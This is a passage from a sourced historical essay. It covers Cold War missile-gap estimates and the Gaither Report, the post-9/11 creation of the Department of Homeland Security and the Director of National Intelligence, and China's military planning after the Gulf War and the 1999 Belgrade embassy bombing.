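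| Total | | $44.22 billion |

The extra spending would have peaked at $11.92 billion in 1961, on top of a defence budget of about $38 billion.

Eisenhower praised the work but told the Council that the country should neither panic nor become complacent. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the United States could write off its European allies if it built shelters and they could not, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Eisenhower also said it would be interesting to see how long the discussion stayed secret. Newspapers published parts of the report before the end of the month, and on 20 December the *Washington Post* published a detailed account by Chalmers Roberts. *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961) attributes the leaks to both officials and panel members. Eisenhower still refused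 to publish the report.

The shelters had little support when the Council discussed them on 16 January 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records the objections. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy doubted that people in cities would pay for shelters that did not protect them from a direct hit. Vice President Nixon predicted "a fantastic boondoggle" in Congress. Supporters argued that shelters could save 50 million lives, but Eisenhower replied that casualties on the scale they were discussing meant the complete destruction of the United States anyway. The Budget Bureau's charts showed that the government could afford the highest-value measures without new taxes, but that adding shelters would produce a five-year deficit of $19 billion. A State Department note records that the Council reduced the shelter programme to research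 and a few prototypes that spring.

*The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* compares the Gaither Report with NSC-68 and suggests that it could have guided a similar build-up if Sputnik had persuaded the administration to raise the defence budget substantially. President Eisenhower, however, did not agree with the panel's plan.

### How the estimates came down

The February 1960 estimate was the first to forecast how many Soviet missiles would be on launchers and ready to fire, instead of the total number of missiles. It also relied more on evidence of what Soviet leaders were doing. Critics mistook these improvements for a trick. After the new Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, said that the forecast now reflected Soviet intentions, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, spent a day defending the estimate before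 hostile senators.

The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The figures for September 1961 come from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) and the rest from Bird and Bird.

| Estimate issued | Forecast for | Army and Navy | Main or CIA figure | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | Low end of main range | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
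| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | Low end of main range | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 50 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Then in service | Same as main figure | 10–25 | About 50 | 4 |
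| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | Same as main figure | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower approved in February 1958, made the largest difference. Its first successful camera mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. To show that the Soviets did not have hundreds of missiles, analysts had to search most of the places where missiles were likely to be. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of those areas, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.

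According to the September estimate, the Soviet ICBM force was small because the first missile, though powerful and reliable, was too cumbersome to deploy widely. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. The estimate also credited them with a much larger medium-range force of 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

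### Who gained, and what Eisenhower could not say

High estimates helped the Air Force most. A large Soviet missile force would give SAC more targets to hit and more losses to allow for, both reasons to buy more bombers and missiles. SAC's intelligence officers suggested that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries. The Army and Navy gained from low estimates because they competed with the Air Force for money. Colleagues therefore distrusted their lower figures, which turned out to be closer to the truth.

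Contractors and politicians had their own reasons for supporting high estimates of the Soviet threat. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Allen Dulles that the CIA was missing Soviet tests. Convair had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before entering service, so the six tests detected could not support a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1960. This reasoning was good, but the small number of tests could equally have meant that the forecast was wrong. Investigators found no extra tests, and over the following months the CIA concluded that the forecast was wrong.

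Lanphier's ally was Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president in 1960. John F. Kennedy, who won the nomination, also campaigned on the missile gap. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the issue influenced the very close election.

Khrushchev, who wanted the world to believe in Soviet strength, announced in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. He was bluffing, but the CIA accepted the statement as fact that year, and the bluff gave the Americans another reason to build missiles.

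Eisenhower had good reason for doubt. He had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap and learned how much of it had rested on a factory that did not exist. But he could not tell Symington about the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, because Congress did not know about them and the flights violated Soviet airspace. The U-2 photographs covered too little of the Soviet Union to have settled the argument anyway.

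### The build-up that went ahead

The United States was probably ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, but it kept expanding its programmes. After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. In March 1961, six months before the corrected estimate, Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 Polaris submarines, compared with the 600 and 18 the Gaither panel had proposed. Kennedy also wanted large sums for fallout shelters but did not get them.

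Exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength helped to justify the American build-up, which continued after the estimates were corrected. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

### The case for caution

SAC's bombers were vulnerable even without a missile gap, because Soviet bombers alone could have caught them on the ground. After the November 1957 meeting, Sprague told Eisenhower privately that on a recent day only a small number of SAC's planes could have taken off within the probable warning time.

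Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta Wohlstetter's husband, had made the general argument in secret studies for RAND, a research organization sponsored by the Air Force. In January 1959 he made it publicly in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that an attack is deterred by the force that would survive a first strike and could retaliate, so comparing the two sides' total numbers does not measure deterrence. About 100 accurate missiles might destroy most of SAC's bases, however many bombers were on them.

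Wohlstetter's argument still depended partly on the inflated estimates. From 1959 RAND received its figures only from the Air Force, including SAC. RAND's analysts thought they were being careful when they assumed an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, because they did not know that other agencies expected far fewer.

Officials inflate a threat when they overstate its probability to win an argument, which is different from recommending caution under uncertainty. A precaution is justified if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds its cost. A nuclear defeat would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified keeping crews on alert and spreading bombers over more bases. An official can recommend such measures and still report honestly that the chance is small.

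### Inflation or honest error?

A forecast can be badly wrong without being inflated, so the test has to be the evidence available when someone made it. In a 2004 article about the case for invading Iraq, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann proposed four signs of threat inflation:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible;
- worst-case answers to many questions that have little to do with each other;
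- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence;
- circular reasoning, such as inferring weapons from hostile aims and hostile aims from the weapons.

Few experts in the missile gap debate were disinterested, since every American service had a budget to defend. British intelligence is the closest thing to an outside check. It worked from much the same raw material but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though it did poorly on shorter-range missiles. Analysts could therefore have reached a lower forecast from the evidence, but those who made a higher one were not necessarily dishonest.

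The CIA's errors look mostly honest. Its analysts shared the Air Force's assumptions in 1957, when the evidence was weakest, and lowered their figures as the expected tests failed to appear. They did so slowly, partly because they intended to adjust the numbers gradually. The circular reasoning behind the original figure of 500 also affected their work, since they had inherited that figure and had no direct evidence for it.

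The Air Force shows more of Kaufmann's signs, especially after 1959. It took the alarming view of Soviet production, concealment and aims. Because it believed the Soviet Union was hiding missiles, photographs of empty fields could not reassure it. In September 1961 it still estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, although the other agencies had seen the same photographs and estimated no more than 25.

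Symington and his fellow Democrats are harder to judge. They mostly heard the Air Force's figures, and the president could not show them the evidence against those figures. Many probably believed what they said. But Dulles had told Symington in person that there had been only six tests, and Symington later told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him.

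## How the September 11 attacks produced Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence

On 11 September 2001, members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon near Washington. Nearly 3,000 people died. American officials had prepared for a mostly imaginary danger during the missile gap debate, but in the years before 2001 they did little to reorganize against a real one that they had described.

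Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a little over a year after the attacks. It didn't create a Director of National Intelligence until more than three years after the attacks, although investigators blamed the failure to stop them largely on the intelligence agencies.

| Step | Date | Days after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House office for homeland security | 8 October 2001 | 27 |
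| President Bush proposes a department | 6 June 2002 | 268 |
| Homeland Security Act becomes law | 25 November 2002 | 440 |
| The department opens | 1 March 2003 | 536 |
| Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act becomes law | 17 December 2004 | 1,193 |

### Ten years of unused recommendations

*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) traces the failure to the way the intelligence agencies worked. The director of central intelligence ran the CIA and was responsible for coordinating a dozen other agencies, but he controlled less than 20 per cent of the intelligence budget. The Secretary of Defense controlled the rest. In a December 1998 memo, the director, George Tenet, declared war on al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. On the day of the attacks, Tenet's Counterterrorist Center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden.

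In January 2000 the CIA watched an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia that Khalid al-Mihdhar attended. He later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The agency learned his full name and that he had a visa for the United States. But its officers did not routinely put al-Qaeda members on the State Department's watch list, and they did not add him until 23 August 2001. By then he had entered the country and started flying lessons.

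Zegart collected twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001 and tracked what became of their 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. By the time of the attacks, the government had fully adopted 35 of them and partly adopted 30. It had adopted another seven to a degree she could not determine, and had done nothing about the other 268, or 79 per cent. Most of the 340 dealt with personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, or recruiting spies.

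The count is a rough measure because it gives a request for more study the same weight as a proposal for a new agency. Some recommendations also conflicted. Nine studies recommended more aggressive human spying, and one recommended less. There is also no baseline for how many such recommendations governments usually adopt. Zegart's stronger evidence is that the official investigations after the attacks identified the same four problems.

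She gives three reasons for the inaction. Organizations find it hard to change their own routines and cultures. Presidents, legislators and officials gain little from reforming intelligence and may lose power by doing so. Authority in Washington is divided, so opponents have many chances to stop a bill.

Some former officials emphasize leadership more. Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, said that his daily meetings with agency heads helped prevent attacks around the turn of the millennium. Zegart replies that the crucial arrest happened because a customs inspector, Diana Dean, noticed a nervous driver leaving a ferry from Canada in December 1999. He had explosives in his car and planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. Dean's agency was not on special alert, and she credited her training and experience.

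### How a White House office became a department

On 31 January 2001, months before the attacks, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman published *Road Map for National Security* (2001). It proposed a cabinet-level National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with several other agencies, according to International Information Programs' *Executive Summary of U.S. Commission on National Security Report* (2001). The commission's executive director later told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that this was a modest change and not a "super agency".

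Bush initially preferred a small White House office to a larger organization, which Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed as "big government". Bush's Executive Order 13228 set up a council to coordinate the government's work against terrorism, as Deseret News (2026) recounts, and he brought in Tom Ridge, the former governor of Pennsylvania, to run the office. The Hart-Rudman commission's director warned that Ridge might succeed only while people were afraid, because the agencies would try to take back their money and missions once the fear faded.

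Light's *The Homeland Security Hash* describes how the White House changed its mind. Ridge soon decided his office was too weak and began pushing to merge the main border agencies, at first with little support. The Democratic-controlled Senate Governmental Affairs Committee had held its first hearing on reorganization the day after the attacks, and in the spring of 2002 it recommended a department built around border security and FEMA. With congressional elections coming in November, the White House did not want to leave the issue to the Democrats, so it decided to propose a larger merger.

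Five White House aides drew up the plan for the Department of Homeland Security in a few weeks. They worked in secret because they expected the affected agencies to defend their jurisdictions. One of them, Richard Falkenrath, chose a nuclear research laboratory for the department by calling a friend and asking which one might fit. When he first met congressional staff, nearly every one raised a problem the group had missed. The plan did not include a policy planning staff or a chief intelligence officer, and the department did not get either until 2005.

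Bush announced the proposal for a Department of Homeland Security on 6 June 2002. FBI agent Coleen Rowley was testifying that day about her office's blocked attempt to investigate a suspicious flight student before the attacks, and the announcement pushed her out of the headlines. Four days later, a *Government Executive* journalist called the plan "almost certainly doomed to fail", a prediction the magazine recalled in *Failure Foretold* (2005).

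Zegart shows that the agencies and their congressional committees fought over the bill. The health secretary worked privately to keep his units out of the department. One Republican-led House committee voted to keep out FEMA and the Coast Guard, and another voted to keep out the Secret Service. Republican leaders gave the final drafting to a special nine-member panel, which overruled the committees. Democrats wanted federal employment protections for the new department's staff, and Republicans accused them of being soft on national security. Bush signed the Act on 25 November, after the elections.

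The department began with about 170,000 employees and had 180,000 by 2007. Congress kept its old committees, and in 2006, according to Light, the department's officials had to testify before 70 committees and other congressional units. In *Turf Wars*, O'Hara and Murphy (2019) still argued for consolidating this oversight, partly because so much testimony left the department's leaders less time for their jobs. Both worked for the House homeland security committee, which would have gained from the change.

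The Hart-Rudman plan supplied the idea of a department built around FEMA and the border agencies, which fits Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before a window opens. The department's size came from the competition between Bush and the Senate Democrats. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that presidents also use reorganizations to gain control over agencies, including work that has little to do with the stated purpose. The dispute over employment protections is consistent with this. But Bush resisted the department for eight months, and his aides chose some of its parts almost casually, so control was probably more a welcome benefit than the original aim.

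### Why intelligence reform took three years

President Bush had a chance to reform intelligence in November 2001. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser who had reviewed the agencies at Bush's request, recommended moving the three largest defence intelligence agencies from the Pentagon to the director of central intelligence. These agencies ran spy satellites, intercepted communications and analysed imagery. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld objected strongly. With the country fighting in Afghanistan, Bush dropped the idea.

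The Homeland Security Act did not fix the problem either. The department's intelligence unit could analyse information but not collect it, and it depended on the CIA and FBI for material. On 28 January 2003, days after Ridge took office as secretary, Bush announced a separate Terrorist Threat Integration Center under the director of central intelligence, which would do much of the work Congress had assigned to Ridge's unit two months earlier. A congressional inquiry had recommended a national intelligence director in December 2002, but the proposal made no progress for a year and a half.

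In Zegart's account, three events in the summer of 2004 changed this. Tenet, the agencies' best-known defender, resigned. A Senate report criticized the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, so candidates in an election year had to answer for votes on a war that was killing Americans. On 22 July the 9/11 Commission, an independent bipartisan body that Congress had created to investigate the attacks, published its final report. It called for a National Intelligence Director to manage the agencies' shared programme. Earlier investigators had considered similar proposals, and the Congressional Research Service advised Congress that August to review their arguments for and against them.

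After the commission reported, its members and the families of people who had died in the attacks lobbied together. For almost five months, they received more national television news coverage than the war in Iraq. Zegart calls them the first interest groups for intelligence reform in American history. The families were not defending an agency's budget, so members of Congress could not easily dismiss them.

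The Pentagon defended its control of most of the intelligence budget. Rumsfeld criticized the bill in private meetings with legislators. On 21 October General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House armed services committee, and argued that only a budget under Pentagon control would guarantee enough support for soldiers in combat. Defence officials had sent Congress similar letters about reform bills in 1992 and 1996, and those bills had failed.

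Pat Roberts, a former Marine who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, replied that no bill he had seen would harm intelligence for troops in the field. Zegart calls the Pentagon's argument a red herring because the reform would not have touched the military chain of command. That goes a little too far, because reformers wanted to use more of the limited satellites and analysts on long-term threats, and a strong Director might sometimes have ranked a commander's request lower. The conflict over priorities was real, but it did not justify leaving the Pentagon with nearly all the power.

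On 20 November the Speaker of the House withdrew the bill because Hunter and another committee chairman opposed it. Bush had given it only mild support. Congress passed a compromise on 8 December, 139 days after the commission's report. That was quick, but the congressional inquiry had already revealed many of the same failures in 2002, so it makes more sense to count from the attacks. On that measure, the reform missed the two-year limit by more than a year.

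### What the Director can order

The Act gave the Director of National Intelligence authority to set priorities for collecting and analysing intelligence across the agencies and to draw up a single national intelligence budget. The Director can also move money between agencies, but needs the consent of the department concerned if the transfers reach $150 million in a year or 5 per cent of the department's available funds. The Director does not command the CIA's operations and cannot dismiss the heads of the defence intelligence agencies. The Act also protects the legal responsibilities of cabinet secretaries, which gives the Secretary of Defense grounds to resist the Director.

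Rumsfeld soon made use of this position. The Act let the Director transfer staff between agencies, but within months a Defense Department directive required the Pentagon's agreement to any transfer that affected its agencies. In a chapter called *Leadership and Management*, a presidential commission on intelligence about Iraqi weapons thought the Director's new powers were substantial. But it called the law "merely a framework" and described the existing system as a loose confederation of 15 organizations.

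John Negroponte became the first Director of National Intelligence in April 2005. That summer his staff asked for more parking spaces at CIA headquarters, and the agency refused. When he announced his resignation in January 2007, the office had 1,500 people, and senators complained that it had become another layer of bureaucracy. The first Secretary of Defense also had broad responsibilities and weak control in 1947, but Congress strengthened his office two years later.

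### Why a merger costs performance first

In September 2002, before the Homeland Security Act passed, Congress's audit office, the GAO, brought together people who had managed or studied large mergers. According to the discussion in GAO (2002), organizations usually perform worse just after combining because managers spend their time joining offices and choosing shared systems instead of on the organization's work, and employees worry about their place in the new structure. The gains come later, after the organization has removed duplicate systems and people have learned to work together. The GAO had found that changes on this scale often take at least five to seven years. They are harder in government, where managers have less freedom and more outsiders have a say.

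Suppose a merger reduces an organization's performance by 10 per cent for three years and then raises it to 5 per cent above the old level. The organization needs another six years to make up the loss, so the merger produces no net gain in its first nine years. If the threat is most urgent at the start, when performance is lowest, even this estimate is too favourable.

Homeland Security had a particularly difficult start. By Light's count, its agencies brought 22 personnel offices, 19 financial systems, 13 contracting units and eight payroll processes. Most also had their own computer systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Homeland Security Bureaucracy Is Born*. The agencies still had to rescue boaters, run flood insurance and collect customs duties while making counterterrorism their top priority. Congress expected the department to manage without more money or staff by eliminating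 duplication, but a merger creates extra work immediately, and those savings are among the last benefits to arrive.

Turnover was also high. In its first four years, the department had two secretaries, three deputy secretaries and three heads of FEMA, and nearly 100,000 employees left.

### Hurricane Katrina and staff morale

FEMA is the clearest example of the harm the merger did. *Government Executive* magazine had rated it among the best federal agencies shortly before it joined the department. Over the next three years, it lost dozens of experienced executives and its direct access to the White House, and money from its natural disaster budget went to counterterrorism. A departmental reorganization then took away its responsibility for preparing for disasters, and with it many of its contacts with state and local officials. Weeks later, in August 2005, Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans,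 and FEMA responded late and badly.

FEMA's merger into Homeland Security was one of several causes of its poor response to Hurricane Katrina. The agency's head, Michael Brown, had come from an association for Arabian horses and had little relevant experience, and Light also faults the White House for reacting slowly. Congress seems to have thought the new structure was partly to blame, because it later restored FEMA's preparedness work and its direct access to the president.

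In a survey that Light reported in 2007, the department's employees rated it last among 36 federal agencies for job satisfaction, management and leadership. The low rating may partly reflect problems that agencies had before the merger. The immigration service, for example, had a long record of mismanagement. But the survey suggests that the department had not yet spread the good practices of the Coast Guard and FEMA to its weaker agencies.

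Some problems have lasted much longer than seven years. The GAO put the department on its list of high-risk government operations in 2003. In *Department of Homeland Security*, Currie (2025) told Congress that the department's information technology and financial management were still on the list, and that 459 GAO recommendations remained open. He also said that measures involving the department had produced $19.5 billion in financial benefits since 2011. Kevin McAleenan, who served as acting secretary in 2019, called the department "unwieldy" in the Government Accountability Project's *The 20-Year Boondoggle*. He remembered headquarters staff trying to direct work they did not understand.

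### Information sharing and the absence of another attack

Information sharing improved unevenly. *The Disaster after 9/11* argues that many people saw the department's failure to connect the intelligence agencies as its greatest. The 2004 Act turned the president's threat centre into the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies sat together and wrote joint reports. Zegart calls it one of the most successful changes of the period. Yet in 2006 each analyst there still had more than half a dozen computers under the desk, because the agencies kept information on nearly thirty incompatible networks. In December 2005, former members of the 9/11 Commission gave the government a D for information sharing.

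The absence of another terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September in the United States is, on its own, weak evidence that the reforms worked, since no attack on that scale had happened there before 2001 either. Tighter airport security and the war against al-Qaeda abroad may also explain it. Reinforced cockpit doors and federal airport screeners made it much harder to repeat the same plot, but the government began introducing both before the Department of Homeland Security existed.

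More direct evidence comes from the ports. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, said in a broadcast carried by WYSU (2008) that a young Coast Guard lieutenant now knew everyone in a port by first name, unlike six years earlier. Zegart later credited intelligence reforms with some major successes, including the killing of bin Laden in 2011, but also listed failures, such as the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. The reforms probably helped agencies cooperate, but the evidence does not show that this required such a large merger.

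### Cuts and expansion in 2025 and 2026

The department has grown since 2025, mainly because of immigration enforcement. In July 2025 Congress gave one of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, about $75 billion over several years on top of its normal budget. By comparison, the whole department's annual discretionary budget was about $60 billion. Airport security staff went without pay for 41 days before President Trump agreed to pay them, according to *Homeland Security*, a statement by the president's Democratic opponents on the House Appropriations Committee. In July 2026 the GAO still had 39 priority recommendations for the department, according to HSToday's *GAO* (2026).

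The Director's office shrank in 2026. Trump said in June that it was unnecessary or too big (Lynch, *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, 2026). His acting Director, Bill Pulte, began by firing six people and sending 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. A source told CBS News that these employees had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Pulte also forced out a deputy director (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026). On 28 July he announced a 30 per cent staff cut, hours before a vote on his successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

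*Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that by late October Clayton was undoing changes made by Pulte and the previous Director, Tulsi Gabbard. In November he was asking some of the removed staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He concentrated on people on loan from the 18 agencies that his office oversees. The office relies heavily on such staff, so a Director can easily shrink it by returning them to their agencies, without abolishing the post that Congress created.

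## How the Gulf War and the Belgrade bombing changed Chinese military planning

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. China took no part in the war, but what its officers saw led it to adopt a new military strategy within two years. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Chinese leaders ordered faster work on weapons that could deter the United States. Both decisions depended on a small number of party leaders and generals because China's leaders did not have to win an election, satisfy a hostile legislature or answer a free press.

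### What Chinese officers saw in the Gulf War

Much of Iraq's equipment was Soviet or Chinese, and some of it was better than that of China's own armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). American stealth aircraft flew over Baghdad largely undetected, precision bombs hit individual buildings, and air attacks disrupted Iraq's command network before the ground battle began. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told the podcast ChinaTalk that the war put years of American development on public display. The Soviet Union had understood this way of fighting but had not been able to carry it out.

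The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission commands it. In early March 1991, days after the fighting stopped, the commission ordered an army-wide study of the Gulf War. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, traces the study through Chinese-language memoirs, speeches and official biographies. Senior officers concluded that high technology was becoming decisive and that China's next war would probably resemble the Gulf War. They also thought the PLA was badly unprepared. In June Jiang Zemin, the party leader, admitted that Chinese weapons lagged far behind and that some of the gaps were growing.

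Before the Gulf War, the PLA had stopped planning mainly for a Soviet invasion. In December 1988 it adopted a strategy for "local wars", limited conflicts on China's periphery, but the strategy did not specify how to fight them or what forces they would require. The Gulf War offered a possible model for both.

### The guidelines of January 1993

China sets its military strategy in documents called strategic guidelines. They identify the likely opponent, the region that matters most, the kind of war to prepare for and the general principles for fighting it. Each set is supposed to lead to new manuals, new training and changes in the forces. China has issued nine sets since 1949, and Fravel counts those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes.

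In a 1991 report, the General Staff linked the Gulf War to the need for new research on strategy, and in January 1992 it sent the commission an assessment of China's security. But the party's leaders were still divided over the 1989 protests around Tiananmen Square, which the army had crushed. Conservatives blamed Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms for the unrest. The PLA was preoccupied with proving its loyalty. Investigators decided that 111 officers had breached discipline, and 21 faced courts martial, including a general who had refused to enforce martial law. The half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing reshuffled posts in ways that benefited political officers, which set professional commanders against them.

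Deng toured southern China in early 1992 to rally support for his reforms, and by the summer he had prevailed. In October a party congress endorsed a "socialist market economy", and the Yang brothers lost their military posts. The new Military Commission then moved quickly, holding a conference on strategy on 4 and 5 December. A working group under Zhang Wannian, the chief of the General Staff, considered whom China might fight, where, in what kind of war and how. The group finished its report on 31 December, and Jiang presented the new strategy on 13 January 1993, 685 days after the Gulf War ceasefire.

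Under the guidelines, the PLA was to prepare to win "local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions". Jiang said the main task was to prevent Taiwan from becoming independent. Liu Huaqing, a vice-chairman of the commission, later described a shift from long defensive battles inland to short, mobile campaigns on the coasts and borders, in which the army, navy and air force would fight together. At the December conference, Zhang Wannian had also called for "assassin's maces", an old Chinese term for secret weapons that strike a powerful enemy's weak points.

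### The Taiwan Strait crisis

In mid-1995 the United States gave a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, whom China suspected of seeking independence. China responded with military exercises and missile launches near Taiwan, and repeated them before Taiwan's presidential election in March 1996. The United States sent aircraft carriers, and China had no comparable force.

China had the missiles partly by chance. Its arms industry, under orders to earn money, had developed them for customers in the Middle East, but the United States pressed China not to export them. China's missile force, which then had only nuclear weapons, needed a role in local wars and offered to use the new missiles. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese strategy, told ChinaTalk that party leaders began to see the missiles' value in meetings from late 1995. Conventional missiles and assassin's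 maces featured prominently in the next five-year defence plan. The military had decided to invest heavily in missiles by January 1996, before the crisis reached its second peak in March and more than three years before the Belgrade bombing.

### The bombing and the leadership's response

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and blamed an outdated map, and President Clinton apologized. The agency was 440 metres away on the same street, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. Chinese leaders believed the attack was deliberate, according to the Arms Control Association's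 *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. The Diplomat's *25 Years Later* (2024) shows students chanting slogans outside the US embassy in Beijing on 8 May, and protests spread across the country.

The Central Military Commission held an emergency meeting immediately after the Belgrade bombing. It decided to speed up work on assassin's maces, and Jiang insisted that China should develop whatever its enemy feared most. *Strengths and Weaknesses of China's Defense Industry and Acquisition System* (Cheung, 2017) bases its account of the meeting on an official biography of Zhang Wannian, then a vice-chairman of the commission.

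Cunningham says in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that Jiang had no strong views about which weapons to buy, but he then told the PLA to find more leverage urgently. Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and compared China's options. Senior officers and weapons scientists had already ruled out threatening to use nuclear weapons first, which they thought would not be credible against another nuclear power, and building forces to match the American ones, which would take too long. The officers recommended precision missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks, and Jiang approved.

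Yue Gang, a retired PLA colonel, recalled to the South China Morning Post that the bombs' precision impressed the PLA because they had penetrated several floors of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and some had reached the basement (*How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call*). But Fravel notes that the Kosovo war also suggested that simple measures, such as camouflaging tanks, could make precision weapons less effective. This was encouraging for a country that could not yet match those weapons.

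### The evidence for the 995 project

The weapons programme that followed the Belgrade bombing of May 1999 became known as the 995 project, after the year and month of the attack. *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (Cheung, 2023) lists the project's leading small group, a high-level steering committee, among the most important bodies in Chinese weapons development. The programme has its own five-year plans and receives money outside the published defence budget. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) states that the weapons begun in response to the bombing included anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealthy fighter aircraft.

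The arrangement had a precedent in the special commission that the party set up under its top leaders in 1962 to oversee nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, because the ordinary defence bureaucracy was too fragmented to manage them. Leaders revived that commission in the late 1980s, so they already had a model for running urgent weapons projects when the embassy was bombed, although they chose the projects afterwards.

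China has never officially acknowledged the 995 project. Cheung inferred its existence from passing references in news reports and military writings, scientists' résumés, and the project lists of companies and university laboratories. There are enough of these references to make the project's existence fairly certain, but its budget and exact founding date are much less so. Cheung calls it a response to the 1999 bombing but dates its establishment to the beginning of the twenty-first century.

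The evidence for the emergency meeting is narrower, because Cheung's account relies on one authorized 2011 biography, whose writers had reason to make Zhang and Jiang look decisive. Cunningham's research supports the general sequence of events, but she acknowledges that no one can tell from open sources what Chinese leaders were thinking. Outsiders knew even less at first. Fisher, in *The PLA's High-Tech Future*, relied on Hong Kong press reports that on New Year's Eve 1999 Jiang had demanded assassin's maces to defeat Taiwan.

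### Belgrade or Taiwan?

Several of these ideas were older than the bombing. Zhang had proposed assassin's maces in 1992, and China had decided to invest heavily in conventional missiles by early 1996. For anti-ship ballistic missiles, the bombing's influence is hard to separate from that of the Taiwan Strait crisis. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"* traces the decision to develop these "carrier killers" partly to the Strait crisis, while Cheung puts them among the programmes that followed Belgrade. They may both be right, since the American carriers gave China a target in 1996 and the bombing brought the work new urgency and money. Cunningham, in *Strategic Substitution*, connects the bombing more closely with the turn to cyberattacks and other information-age weapons.

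China's defence budget was already growing rapidly before the Belgrade bombing. Official accounts show that it rose from about 29 billion yuan in 1990 to 64 billion in 1995, 81 billion in 1997 and 108 billion in 1999. Inflation offset much of the early increase, and the budget shrank as a share of GDP because the economy grew faster. The South China Morning Post reports that this share reached a low of 1.03 per cent in 1997 and that the budget grew by double-digit percentages for more than a decade from 1999. But spending rose by about 15 per cent in both 1998 and 1999, and the government had presented the 1999 budget two months before the bombing. Spending then rose by about 12 per cent in 2000 and 19 per cent in 2001.

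The published budget therefore shows no sudden jump after Belgrade, but it leaves out most weapons research, including the 995 project. Air University's *The Dragon Awakes* cites Western estimates that China actually spent $30 billion to $35 billion a year on defence, more than twice the official figure for 1999. Spending could have surged without appearing in the published accounts. The bombing most likely sped up and enlarged an effort that the Taiwan crisis had already started.

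### Three theories of military change

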